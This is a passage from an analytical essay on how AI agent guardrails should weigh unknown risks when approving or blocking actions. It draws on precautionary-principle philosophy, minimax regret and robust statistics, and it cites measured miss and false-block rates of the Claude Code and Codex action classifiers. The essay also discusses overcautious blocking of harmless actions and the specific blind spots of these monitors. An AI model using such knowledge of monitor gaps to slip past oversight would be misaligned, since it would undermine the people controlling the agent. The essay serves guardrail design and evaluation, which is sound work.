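Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich independently tested Claude Code's check. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, they wrote 128 scenarios about routine jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. An AI judge labelled the 253 resulting actions as safe or dangerous, with some human checking.

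| Check | Measured by | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | Anthropic | 8.5% | 6.6% of real cases, 1.8% of synthetic |
| Claude Code, both stages | Anthropic | 0.4% | 17% of real cases, 5.7% of synthetic |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.9% | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach |
| Claude Code, independent test | University researchers, reported by besthub.dev | 19.8% | 81.0% |

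The first two rows come closest to showing the downside of caution. The first stage alone blocks about 21 times as many harmless actions as the full check, but it misses fewer dangerous ones. The size of this safety benefit is uncertain because 17% of 52 cases is only nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Changing ε also can't reproduce the effect of the second stage, which rechecks each flagged action and releases most of the harmless ones, whereas a smaller constant ε would raise the threshold for every action alike.

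The two sets of figures for Claude Code differ mainly because the university researchers chose tool calls that are hard to judge, while most everyday ones are easy. Some actions also never reached the classifier, so no choice of r could have stopped them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which cites the same 81% miss rate, reports that 36.8% of the actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

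A false block does little harm if the agent can recover from it. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to review and the check denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Anthropic treats a false block as one wasted attempt, and Claude Code turns to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. If ε is above C, though, the rule blocks every retry too, so an agent with Claude Code's limits would have to ask for help after its first three actions.

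A guardrail that sends people too many harmless actions to approve may also make them worse at spotting dangerous ones. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, but they also got worse as requests accumulated, from stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

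#### Identical commands with different effects

If a harmless action and a dangerous one look the same to the guardrail, they have the same h(a), and a constant ε can't separate them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 such pairs in *Shall We Approve?*. In each pair, the user's request and the agent's command are identical, but the tool that the command runs is harmless in one case and deletes or overwrites a protected file in the other. Approvers that relied on text blocked the harmless cases along with the dangerous ones.

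Wu and colleagues compared six existing systems with their own, Caper, which runs the command in a sandbox before deciding. A language model reads a report of what the command did and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Using predicted effects instead of observed ones reduced harm but not false blocks. Caper's advantage therefore came from better evidence about each command, which a stricter threshold would not have supplied. However, its report would miss some effects, such as a scheduled job on a live server outside the sandbox.

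*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, so some errors will remain however good the evidence is.

#### Other guardrails, and a case where blocking helped

Checks on other parts of an AI system also block many harmless cases. *PerMIT* (2026) tests gates that protect an agent's long-term memory. Gates run by language models rejected 8% to 32% of harmless operations, while a gate that was always given the right answer rejected none. The larger of two small checking models did better with some agents and worse with others, so a checker's size did not reliably predict how many harmless operations it would reject.

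In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested models that screen users' requests and refuse those they classify as harmful. On 5,711 harmless requests and 3,063 harmful ones, Llama Guard 3 caught 96% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian caught 89% and wrongly flagged 8%. These are two different models rather than one model at two thresholds, and they screen requests, not actions. Still, the comparison shows that a high detection rate is little evidence of a guardrail's value without the false-block rate.

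*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that blocking actions need not make an agent less useful. The researchers tested agents for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. When the safety rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The researchers then enforced those rules in code, which can, for example, block the cancellation of a flight that the passenger has already taken. Enforcement eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more.

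One explanation Hong and colleagues offer is that a specific refusal gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a safe alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. Their rules cover known harms with precise conditions, unlike a penalty for dangers that nobody has described. If that penalty is a constant ε below C, the agent can learn from a block only that h(a) should be lower. If ε is above C, a block gives the agent no useful feedback, because no alternative would pass.

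## What should the rule assume about refusing to act?

The derivation of r = 1 assumed that blocking an action has value 0 whatever turns out to be true. That can be wrong, because the catch-all includes explanations under which refusing to act is disastrous, as well as ones under which acting is. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old snapshots because a storage pool is nearly full, and the guardrail estimates the chance that the deletion will make live customer records unavailable. The live database may use the same pool, a possibility nobody listed. If it does, the records will become unavailable when the pool fills up, and blocking the deletion will cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

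### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle in environmental law has the same problem, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. The strong principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein does not object to weak versions, which only rule out using a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

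Precautions can do harm by withholding a benefit. Long testing protects people from unsafe drugs but keeps useful ones from patients who need them. Precautions can also replace one risk with another, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. A proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and push people towards private wells, which can contain far more arsenic. A principle that forbids any possible risk would therefore rule out both the old limit and the new one.

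Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider just some of the risks. They mind losses from a change more than missing its benefits, and they tend to assume that leaving things alone is safe. A guardrail that calculates U(a) for the action but nothing for the block similarly leaves out the risks of blocking.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man. They say that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe threats, and that case studies of past regulation suggest the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The first point does little to help the worst-case assignment, which covers dangers that nobody has described. The second is more useful because designers can check it in their own systems.

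In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel agrees that the objection needs a better answer than it has usually received. One common reply is to ignore threats that fall below some standard of evidence, but this fails when the precaution's side effects meet the same standard. Another reply is to consider only the danger at hand. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then count the infection but not the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious side effect.

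Steel's own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. A version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence for that harm meets the standard. Consistency means that the same version must not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test.

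A guardrail that blocks an action whenever an unlisted explanation could lead to harm fails the consistency test, because an unlisted explanation could also make the block harmful. A narrower version might block any action that permanently destroys data if nobody has checked what depends on that data. This version usually passes, since a block usually destroys nothing, but it fails if blocking a deletion would leave a storage pool full and corrupt the live records. Designers therefore have to test blocking in each kind of situation, and they can't exempt it by wording the rule to cover only "actions".

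In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel treats climate change as potentially catastrophic but a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of world output as not catastrophic, so the same version of the principle can recommend the tax without also recommending against it. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the kinds of harm remain vague, leaving unclear what makes something an economic catastrophe and how to compare it with a health catastrophe. A guardrail avoids some of this vagueness because its designers name the harm in advance. But naming the harm doesn't ensure consistency, since refusing to free up space can cause the outage they named.

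The review also warns that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because precaution affects the scientific evidence, the choice of decision rule and the rule itself. A guardrail would have this problem if its designers told a model to report pessimistic probabilities, then set r to 1 and also lowered C.

### What happens when both options have the same worst case

If the catch-all could bring any outcome whatever the guardrail does, then approving the action, blocking it, asking an engineer and shutting the agent down all have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. This case doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

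Some strict formulations of precaution don't allow ordinary benefits to break the tie. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines one with two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable, and if they are equally likely to do so, neither is ruled out. Suppose two deletion plans have the same chance of destroying live records, but the first is more likely to free plenty of space. The second clause makes both plans acceptable. A very plausible principle implies that only the first is, because it is the same gamble with a better chance of the better result.

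Stewart extends a result by the philosopher Martin Peterson, proving that the two requirements conflict even if many probabilities and values can't be compared. Stewart notes that a supporter of precaution might give up the second clause and let other considerations decide between equally dangerous options. For a guardrail, those considerations will often favour acting, since an agent usually proposes an action because it is useful.

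Maxmin expected utility keeps the modelled probabilities, so it doesn't produce a complete tie, but the unexplained probability still has almost no effect. Let h₀ be the modelled probability of harm if the guardrail blocks the action. As before, b is the value of completing the action and D is the loss if harm occurs. If harm is certain under the catch-all for either choice, the two expected utilities are

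approve: b − D·[(1 − ε)·h(a) + ε]

block: −D·[(1 − ε)·h₀ + ε]

Approving is at least as good as blocking when

(1 − ε)·(h(a) − h₀) ≤ b/D

The separate ε terms cancel, leaving the factor 1 − ε, which makes the rule slightly more permissive. In the original deletion example, h(a) is 0.005, ε is 0.006 and the threshold b/D is 0.01. If h₀ is 0, the left-hand side is 0.00497, so the guardrail approves the deletion. When ε counted only against acting, the estimate was 0.01097, so the guardrail blocked the deletion. All the extra caution from r = 1 therefore comes from assuming that blocking is safer than acting when the catch-all is true.

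### Comparing the action with abstaining

Some guardrails explicitly estimate the risk of refusing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues define a trigger rule for a system that answers questions. Before releasing an answer, the system predicts the probability of a named harm if it releases the answer and the probability if it abstains. It converts both to log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), subtracts the second from the first, and treats a negative result as zero. The system withholds the answer if the result reaches a fixed margin.

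Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a margin of 1 allows any smaller increase. Because the rule is relative, a rise in the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 20 in a million counts almost the same as a rise from 100 in a million to 2,000 in a million. The excess is about 3.0 in both cases.

This makes the rule strict when abstaining is very safe and lenient when it is dangerous. If abstaining carries a 20% chance of harm and releasing the answer carries a 30% chance, the excess is only about 0.54. A margin of 1 would allow the release, although it adds ten percentage points to the risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit the rule to cases where withholding is the conservative option and nothing happens by default when the system abstains. Where abstaining is risky, they say the threshold needs separate analysis. A guardrail that decides on actions needs a conservative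 default action or policy to replace a risky one.

The paper has no separate term for the catch-all, so this calculation extends its rule. Suppose the modelled probability of harm is 0.002 if the agent deletes the snapshots and 0.0001 if it abstains, and ε is 0.01. The designers can leave ε out, count it as harm for both options, or count it as harm for only one.

| Where the remainder counts as harm | Harm if the agent acts | Harm if it abstains | Difference in probability | Excess log-odds |
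|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder left out | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 3.0 |
| Both sides | 0.0120 | 0.0101 | 0.0019 | 0.17 |
| Acting only | 0.0120 | 0.0001 | 0.0119 | 4.8 |
| Abstaining only | 0.0020 | 0.0101 | −0.0081 | 0 |

With a margin of 1, the guardrail blocks the deletion if it leaves out the unexplained probability, but approves it if it assumes the worst for both acting and abstaining. Applying the same pessimistic assumption to both options makes this rule much more permissive. The difference in probability of harm hardly changes, but the ratio of the odds of harm from acting to the odds from abstaining falls from 20 to 1.2.

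Even a small ε has a large effect. Adding an ε of about 0.001 to both estimates is enough to get this deletion approved. If a designer added an ε of 0.01 to both as an extra safeguard, the guardrail's limit on modelled harm probability would rise from about 0.00027 to about 0.017, more than a sixtyfold increase.

Bengio and colleagues' caveat explains why. Assuming the worst about abstaining raises its risk from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the guardrail no longer compares the action with a safe default. The same thing happens if the remainder represents a real danger that is present whatever the agent does, such as a fire in the data centre. The deletion adds as much risk as before, but that added risk is smaller relative to the background risk. A rule based on the difference in probability would avoid this problem.

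Counting the remainder only against acting has the opposite effect. Even an action with no modelled risk would have an excess of about 4.6, so the guardrail would block every action at any margin below that. With a margin of 1, it would block every action once ε, the unexplained probability, exceeded about 0.00027. This threshold gets lower as abstaining appears safer.

The paper's limits on extreme probabilities can weaken the rule in a similar way. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to either with a fixed minimum or maximum. If the minimum were 0.001, the guardrail would treat the 0.0001 risk of abstaining as 0.001, and the excess would drop from 3.0 to 0.69 without any change in the evidence. The minimum therefore needs to be well below the risk of abstaining.

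### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another way to compare acting and refusing. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it is worth than the best option in that state. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across states is smallest.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference from maximin with an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals have a value of −5.

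| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of treating | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Value of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Regret of treating | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret of doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. Minimax regret favors treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution gives up.

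Minimax regret also suggests a value for r. Dominitz and Manski describe a clinician who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, knowing only a range for the probability of illness. If aggressive treatment works equally well whether or not the patient is ill, a clinician using minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range with the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

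The same reasoning applies to a guardrail if a block is worth 0 and r could be anything from 0 to 1. The regret of approving is largest when r is 1, and equals D·[(1 − ε)·h(a) + ε] − b. The regret of blocking is largest when r is 0, and equals b − D·(1 − ε)·h(a). The guardrail should approve if the first is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − ε)·h(a) + ε/2 ≤ b/D

This is the original rule with r = 0.5. In the first deletion example, with ε = 0.006, the left-hand side is about 0.0080 and the guardrail approves. The principle of insufficient reason also gave r = 0.5, but its answer changed when we split the harm into two kinds. Minimax regret depends only on the ends of the range, not on how we label the harms.

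However, this result still assumes that blocking is safe. If the harm rates of approving and blocking under the catch-all could each independently be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoint of their difference is zero and the separate ε terms cancel, as they did under maxmin expected utility. Neither rule therefore leads to caution when we are equally ignorant about both options.

### Degrees of membership

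Dominitz and Manski's theory, published in November 2026, lets designers state how the two options might differ when none of their hypotheses is true. Classical decision theory treats each state of the world as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski borrow from fuzzy set theory and give each state a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1. They also include a residual state for everything that has no label.

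Degrees of membership don't have to sum to 1. A designer can give "staging only" a degree of 1, "shared volume" 0.6 and the residual state 0.1, and later raise the last figure to 0.2 without changing the others. With probabilities, raising one means lowering at least one other.

Dominitz and Manski propose three conditions for a reasonable decision rule, at first setting the residual state aside:

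- If one option is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in at least one, the rule must not rank it lower.
- States with zero membership must not affect the choice.
- If the rule picks an option that would be best in a particular state, giving that state more membership must not make the rule switch to an option that would not be best there.

They then multiply the values in each state by that state's degree of membership and apply three familiar rules. Weighted expected welfare adds up the results for each option, and weighted minimax regret compares each option's largest weighted regret. Both satisfy all three conditions, but weighted maximin, which compares each option's lowest weighted value, can violate the last two.

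The second condition is easy to violate. If every outcome has a positive value, adding an impossible state gives every option a weighted value of 0 in that state. Since 0 is now each option's lowest value, all options tie because of a state the designers have ruled out.

For the third condition, suppose that if the volume serves only staging, approving a deletion is worth 4 and refusing 3. If the live system shares the volume, approving is worth 2 and refusing 5. The shared-volume state has a membership of 1.

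| Membership of "staging only" | Lowest weighted value of approving | Lowest weighted value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | approve |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | refuse |

Approving is the better option if the volume serves staging only, yet raising that state's membership from 0.25 to 1 makes the rule refuse. At 0.25, the low weight shrinks the values in that state so much that they are the lowest for both options, so the rule approves. At 1, the lowest value of approving comes from the other state.

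Dominitz and Manski's example of this violation assumes that all values are negative, but then the switch can't happen, because a higher weight makes a negative value even lower. The violation requires some positive values, as in the table. Designers who score every outcome as a loss would not encounter it, but their rule would still depend on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 10 from all four values above leaves every comparison between outcomes the same, but weighted maximin then selects refusal at both levels of membership. The choices under the other two rules would stay the same, because those rules depend only on differences between options.

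### Putting bounds on the residual state

Once the residual state is included, a rule needs some information about how good or bad each option would be in that state. Dominitz and Manski bound the difference in value between the two options. Manski and the economist John Pepper had used a similar method to study handgun laws. They assumed that without a new law, crime would have changed by no more than a chosen amount, whereas other researchers might assume it would have stayed the same.

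Suppose approving a deletion is better than refusing by a total of 0.5 across the labelled states, weighted by membership. The residual state has a weight of 0.1, and the designers think refusing would be better there by between 2 and 20. Refusal's weighted advantage in that state is then between 0.2 and 2.

Weighted expected welfare doesn't settle whether to approve or refuse, because approving is better if refusal's weighted advantage is 0.2 and worse if it is 2. The rule would favour approving if the designers could lower the upper bound from 20 to 5, and refusing if they could raise the lower bound from 2 to 5.

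Weighted minimax regret can select an action without narrower bounds. The largest regret of approving is at least 2, from the residual state. If the largest weighted regret of refusing is 0.5, the same as approval's overall lead, the rule selects refusal. But refusing can have a larger regret than that if large differences in individual states partly cancel. For example, suppose approving leads by 3 in one labelled state and trails by 2.5 in another. Its overall lead is still 0.5, but the largest regret is 3 for refusing and 2.5 for approving, so the rule selects approval.

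The next table shows how the verdict changes with the bounds when approving is at least as good as refusing in every labelled state and the largest weighted regret of refusing in those states is 0.5.

| Refusal's advantage in the residual state | Weighted expected welfare | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | no verdict | refuse |
| 6 to 20 | refuse | refuse |
| −20 to 20 | no verdict | tie |
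| −20 to 2 | approve | approve |

Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle as a bound of the kind in the first two rows. Only one option is open to unpleasant surprises, so the safe option's advantage in the residual state is never negative and could be large. They take this idea from Grant and Quiggin and apply it to climate policy, where cutting emissions slowly might turn out worse than any existing model predicts. On this interpretation, precaution is a claim about the world that designers have to defend. If they can say only that either option might be much better than the other, as in the third row, even minimax regret gives them no reason to refuse.

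Data may not help much to determine the weight of the residual state. Dominitz and Manski suggest that someone using weighted expected welfare could update degrees of membership with Bayes' rule. For the residual state, this would require the probability of the data if no labelled state is true, which is the missing number x. With weighted minimax regret, the decision maker commits to a procedure before seeing the data, and the weights stay fixed. A guardrail using that rule would avoid the runaway increase in ε caused by setting x to 1, but its allowance for the unknown would stay the same even after years without a surprise.

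The designers can still look for evidence of how the two options differ. For a routine clean-up, they have a good reason to think refusing is safer. The system was working yesterday with the snapshots in place, and a block leaves them there. Selection is another reason, because it can make hidden harm more common among the actions an agent proposes but doesn't make a block more likely to cause hidden harm.

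In the earlier selection example, the chosen action had about a one in three chance of doing harm if the catch-all was true. Suppose leaving the system alone has a 1% chance of doing harm in that case. With the numbers from the trigger-rule example, the excess log-odds are then about 3.3. This is close to the 3.0 that the rule gives without the remainder, and well below the 4.8 that results from assuming the worst only about acting.

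These reasons don't apply if the storage pool is an hour from filling up. Past safe operation is then poor evidence about what will happen next, and the designers might put the harm rate for refusing at one in three as well. The excess would fall to about 0.44, and a guardrail with a margin of 1 would approve the deletion. Whether it should approve depends on what else the system could do in that hour, such as adding storage or moving the live database to another pool.

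## How much does the verdict depend on how the worst case is defined?

Sometimes the verdict depends entirely on how the worst case is defined. Two teams can agree on the evidence, on ε and on assuming the worst, yet reach opposite verdicts on the same action because they divide up the catch-all differently, consider different maximum losses, allow different kinds of unlisted explanation or define the harm differently. To isolate the effect of these choices, suppose again that blocking an action is safe.

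### Dividing up the catch-all

In the earlier example with three theories about a storage volume, a catch-all with a posterior of 0.06 passed the maximum rule's cutoff of α = 0.05 and raised the bound to 1. Suppose an engineer splits the catch-all into "something unlisted in the software" and "something unlisted in the hardware", each with a posterior of 0.03. The half that ranks first now needs at least 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485 to enter the plausible set, and the other needs 0.05. Both fall short, so the bound returns to 0.2.

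That is still too high for this deletion if the approval threshold is 0.01. But all three theories give some actions, such as reading a file, a harm probability of at most 0.001. The guardrail blocks such an action before the split and approves it afterwards, although nobody has learned anything. Even splitting "none of the theories is true" by whether an unrelated coin toss landed heads or tails would have this effect.

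The averaging rule gives about 0.081 for the deletion with or without the split, because the halves still add up to 0.06. The designers have to keep that total fixed. An engineer who estimates each half from scratch may well arrive at 0.04 for both, which would raise the total to 0.08.

Modelled theories have the same problem. If the designers divide the "current bookings" theory, with its posterior of 0.1, into three equal versions for three booking formats, all three miss the cutoff. The bound drops from 0.2 to 0.005 and the guardrail approves the deletion. Splitting a harmless theory can have the opposite effect. With α = 0.15, the bookings theory was outside the set. If the designers divide "nothing" into 12 equal versions, each has a posterior of 0.05 and ranks below the bookings theory. The bookings theory's posterior is now a quarter of the total for itself and the theories ranked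 above it, so it enters the set and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

All of this is consistent with the theorem behind the rule. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow a list to contain the same theory more than once. But their guarantee depends on the true theory's prior, which splitting reduces. With three equally probable theories and α = 0.05, the true theory has a guaranteed probability of 85% of staying in the set. Splitting it into two versions with equal priors lowers that to 70% for each version, and splitting it into seven leaves no guarantee.

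A different cutoff would avoid the problem. The guardrail could take as its bound the largest number m for which the theories with a harm probability of at least m have a combined posterior of at least α. Splitting a theory doesn't change combined posteriors. The guarantee still holds, because if the true theory's posterior is at least α, so is the combined posterior of all theories at least as pessimistic as the true one. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this version, and it shares one drawback with theirs, which is that the bound jumps to 1 for every action as soon as ε reaches α.

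### How large a loss to consider

A yes-or-no definition of harm counts every harm as equally bad. If the designers grade harm instead, they have to decide how bad the worst outcome could be. Let us measure losses in multiples of the benefit of completing the action, so that the guardrail approves if the expected loss is at most 1. With the worst-case assignment, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(a) + ε·L

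where ℓ(a) is the average loss under the modelled hypotheses and L is the largest loss the designers consider. The table shows how much the second term adds when ε is only 0.0001.

| Largest loss considered | Loss added when ε = 0.0001 | Guardrail blocks everything if ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 100 | one in a million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | one in a billion |

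Most safe-looking actions still pass when the maximum is 1,000, but none do when it is a billion. With the higher maximum, an audit would need about three billion reviews with no missing explanations to show that ε is low enough.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. The man doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. However improbable the man finds the promise, some offer is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

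The worst-case assignment puts the whole of ε on the largest loss, so raising the maximum from 1,000 to a billion multiplies the second term by a million while the probability stays at ε. This rules out the reply that bigger promises are less believable, and that the probability should therefore shrink at least as fast as the mugger's offer grows. Even without a mugger, an engineer can reverse the verdict by thinking of a worse disaster during a planning meeting.

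The designers could put a ceiling on losses. This is easy to defend if the ceiling is a fact about the system. If a company has 50,000 customer records and the agent can't reach anything else, the deletion can't lose more than 50,000 records under any explanation, though the claim about what the agent can reach might itself be wrong for an unlisted reason. A ceiling on how much losses matter is harder to accept. Suppose the guardrail treats every loss above 1,000 records as a loss of 1,000. It then rates a 0.9% chance of losing a million records as less bad than a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because it calculates an expected loss of 9 records for the first and 10 for the second.

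Still, without a ceiling of either kind, one remote possibility can outweigh everything the designers know. A factual ceiling is better where one exists, but for a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, the only one may be the whole human population.

Another option is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. A minimum stops the mugger, and it matches how people treat most remote dangers. But it fails when an agent takes many small risks. If each of 5,000 actions has an independent 0.00005 chance of disaster, a guardrail with Buffon's minimum ignores every one of them, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 22%. Applying the minimum to the whole deployment would fix that, but the verdict would still depend on wording. An ε of 0.00015 counts when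 it is assigned to one possibility, but if someone splits that possibility into two equally likely ones, each falls below the minimum and is ignored.

### Which unlisted explanations to allow

Both options limit the size of the loss or its probability. The designers could instead limit what the unlisted explanations can be like, and robust statistics has a standard method for this. *Bayesian Robustness* (2019) describes a model Peter Huber introduced in 1964, in which each data point comes from the distribution of interest, P, with probability 1 − ε, and from an arbitrary distribution, Q, with probability ε. The data then follow the mixture (1 − ε)·P + ε·Q, known as an ε-contamination model. The aim, according to *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), is to find methods that still give reasonable conclusions when the ideal model is only approximately true.

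Bayesian statisticians apply the same idea to priors. Berger and Berliner's *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (1986) studies the range of posterior probabilities possible when the prior can be any member of such a class.

For a guardrail, P corresponds to the modelled hypotheses and gives harm probability h(a). If Q can give harm any probability from 0 to 1, the highest probability of harm in the range is (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε, the worst-case assignment.

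This assumes that the designers add Q after accounting for the data. If they add it to the prior, they can also choose a Q that fits the data perfectly, which amounts to setting both x and r to 1. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) restates a 1973 formula of Huber's for this case. In the first deletion example, with a prior weight of 0.01 for Q, the highest possible probability of harm under this formula is about 0.0174, compared with 0.0150 if Q's weight stayed at 0.01. As before, the gap widens with every record.

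Q doesn't have to be arbitrary. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008), using Berger's definition, lets Q come from any set that gives the class a plausible range of priors. One well-studied restriction, the subject of the doctoral thesis *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)*, is that Q has a single peak.

Such a restriction can reverse a verdict. Suppose the harm is that more than 70% of a company's customer records become unavailable. If Q is arbitrary, r is 1. Now suppose the designers assume that larger losses are never more likely than smaller ones under the unlisted explanations, which puts the single peak at zero. The most pessimistic remaining Q spreads its probability evenly between losing nothing and losing everything, so the chance of losing more than 70% of the records is 30% and r falls to 0.3. With h(a)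 = 0.005 and ε = 0.006, U(a) drops from about 0.0110 to 0.0068, and the guardrail approves the deletion. It would block the deletion only if ε were above about 0.017.

The assumption is probably false for this system, because deleting a volume tends to destroy everything on it. If the volume matters at all, the loss is likely to be large. The PocketOS deletion destroyed both the live data and the backups. Once the designers allow a second peak at total loss, r goes back to 1. The assumption also makes no difference if the harm is losing any records at all, because an even spread makes some loss certain. For graded losses, it only halves the second term in the earlier formula, which helps little when that term is 100,000.

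Past surprises would provide better support for a restriction. In the earlier audit of 2,000 deletions, engineers found 12 whose true explanation was missing from the list. If none of the 12 had done harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on r would be about 0.22, and a ceiling of 0.3 would be reasonable for similar deletions. If even one had done harm, the limit would be about 0.34, and the designers could not defend 0.3 from this evidence.

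The comparison with robust statistics also has a limit. In Huber's model, ε is the probability that any one data point is bad. If 1% of a thousand readings are nonsense, the median barely moves, because the good readings far outnumber the bad ones. A guardrail's ε is the probability that its whole list of hypotheses is wrong. If that happens, all its estimates may be wrong together, with no good ones to outnumber them.

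### What counts as harm

The designers define the event that all these probabilities refer to, and a small change in their definition can matter more than the choice between r = 0.3 and r = 1.

The verdict can depend on the time horizon used to define harm. For example, an agent might propose to delete an old backup when there is a 0.05% chance each day that the company will need the backup and lose records because it is gone. The probability of losing records is about 0.35% within a week and about 1.5% within 30 days, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold approves the deletion under the first definition and blocks it under the second. The verdict changes at 21 days, even with ε at zero. A horizon of several years would also include many losses that would have happened anyway, so the designers would have to compare the risk of loss if the deletion is approved with the risk if it is blocked.

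The designers also have to decide whether attempts count as part of the worst case. Suppose a volume has a 3% chance of holding live records, and a lock stops nine out of ten deletions of live volumes. The chance of losing records is 0.3%, but the chance of attempting to delete them is 3%. Counting attempts makes sense if the lock might fail for a reason nobody has listed, but it blocks many actions that the lock would have made safe.

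Bengio and colleagues point out that if tampering with the harm records counts as harm in itself under the true theory, and α is low enough to keep that theory in the plausible set, the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance of tampering, before the records become unreliable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al.) limits its safety argument to harms that could not easily happen by chance because they require many coordinated errors by the predictor. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on which harm is chosen. A deleted database fits poorly, because a single wrong estimate can cause it.

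Finally, someone has to interpret the specification. Suppose it says that customer records must stay available, and a deletion is certain to interrupt access for two minutes. This is harm on a strict reading, but on a lenient reading that counts only interruptions of an hour or more, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 approach treats such ambiguity as part of the posterior. If the strict reading has a probability of 0.5%, the average chance of harm is about 0.6% and the guardrail approves the deletion. At 2%, the average is about 2.1% and the guardrail blocks it.

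Assuming the worst about meaning would be a mistake, since someone can find a reading that forbids almost any action. It is also unnecessary, because the company can decide how many minutes of interruption it will accept, even though nobody can decide what an undocumented job does. The company should set that limit before the agent proposes anything, so that the reading can't be chosen to fit the action.

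### A worst-case rule in American law

American environmental law once had a worst-case rule, and its critics complained that the worst case had no clear definition. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, included the worst-case rule in regulations that became binding on most agencies in July 1979. The original rule, reprinted in the Federal Register (1986), required an agency that lacked essential information about environmental harm to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get the information but still wanted to proceed, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. The rule was milder than setting r to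 1 in a guardrail, because agencies could still act once they had described the worst case.

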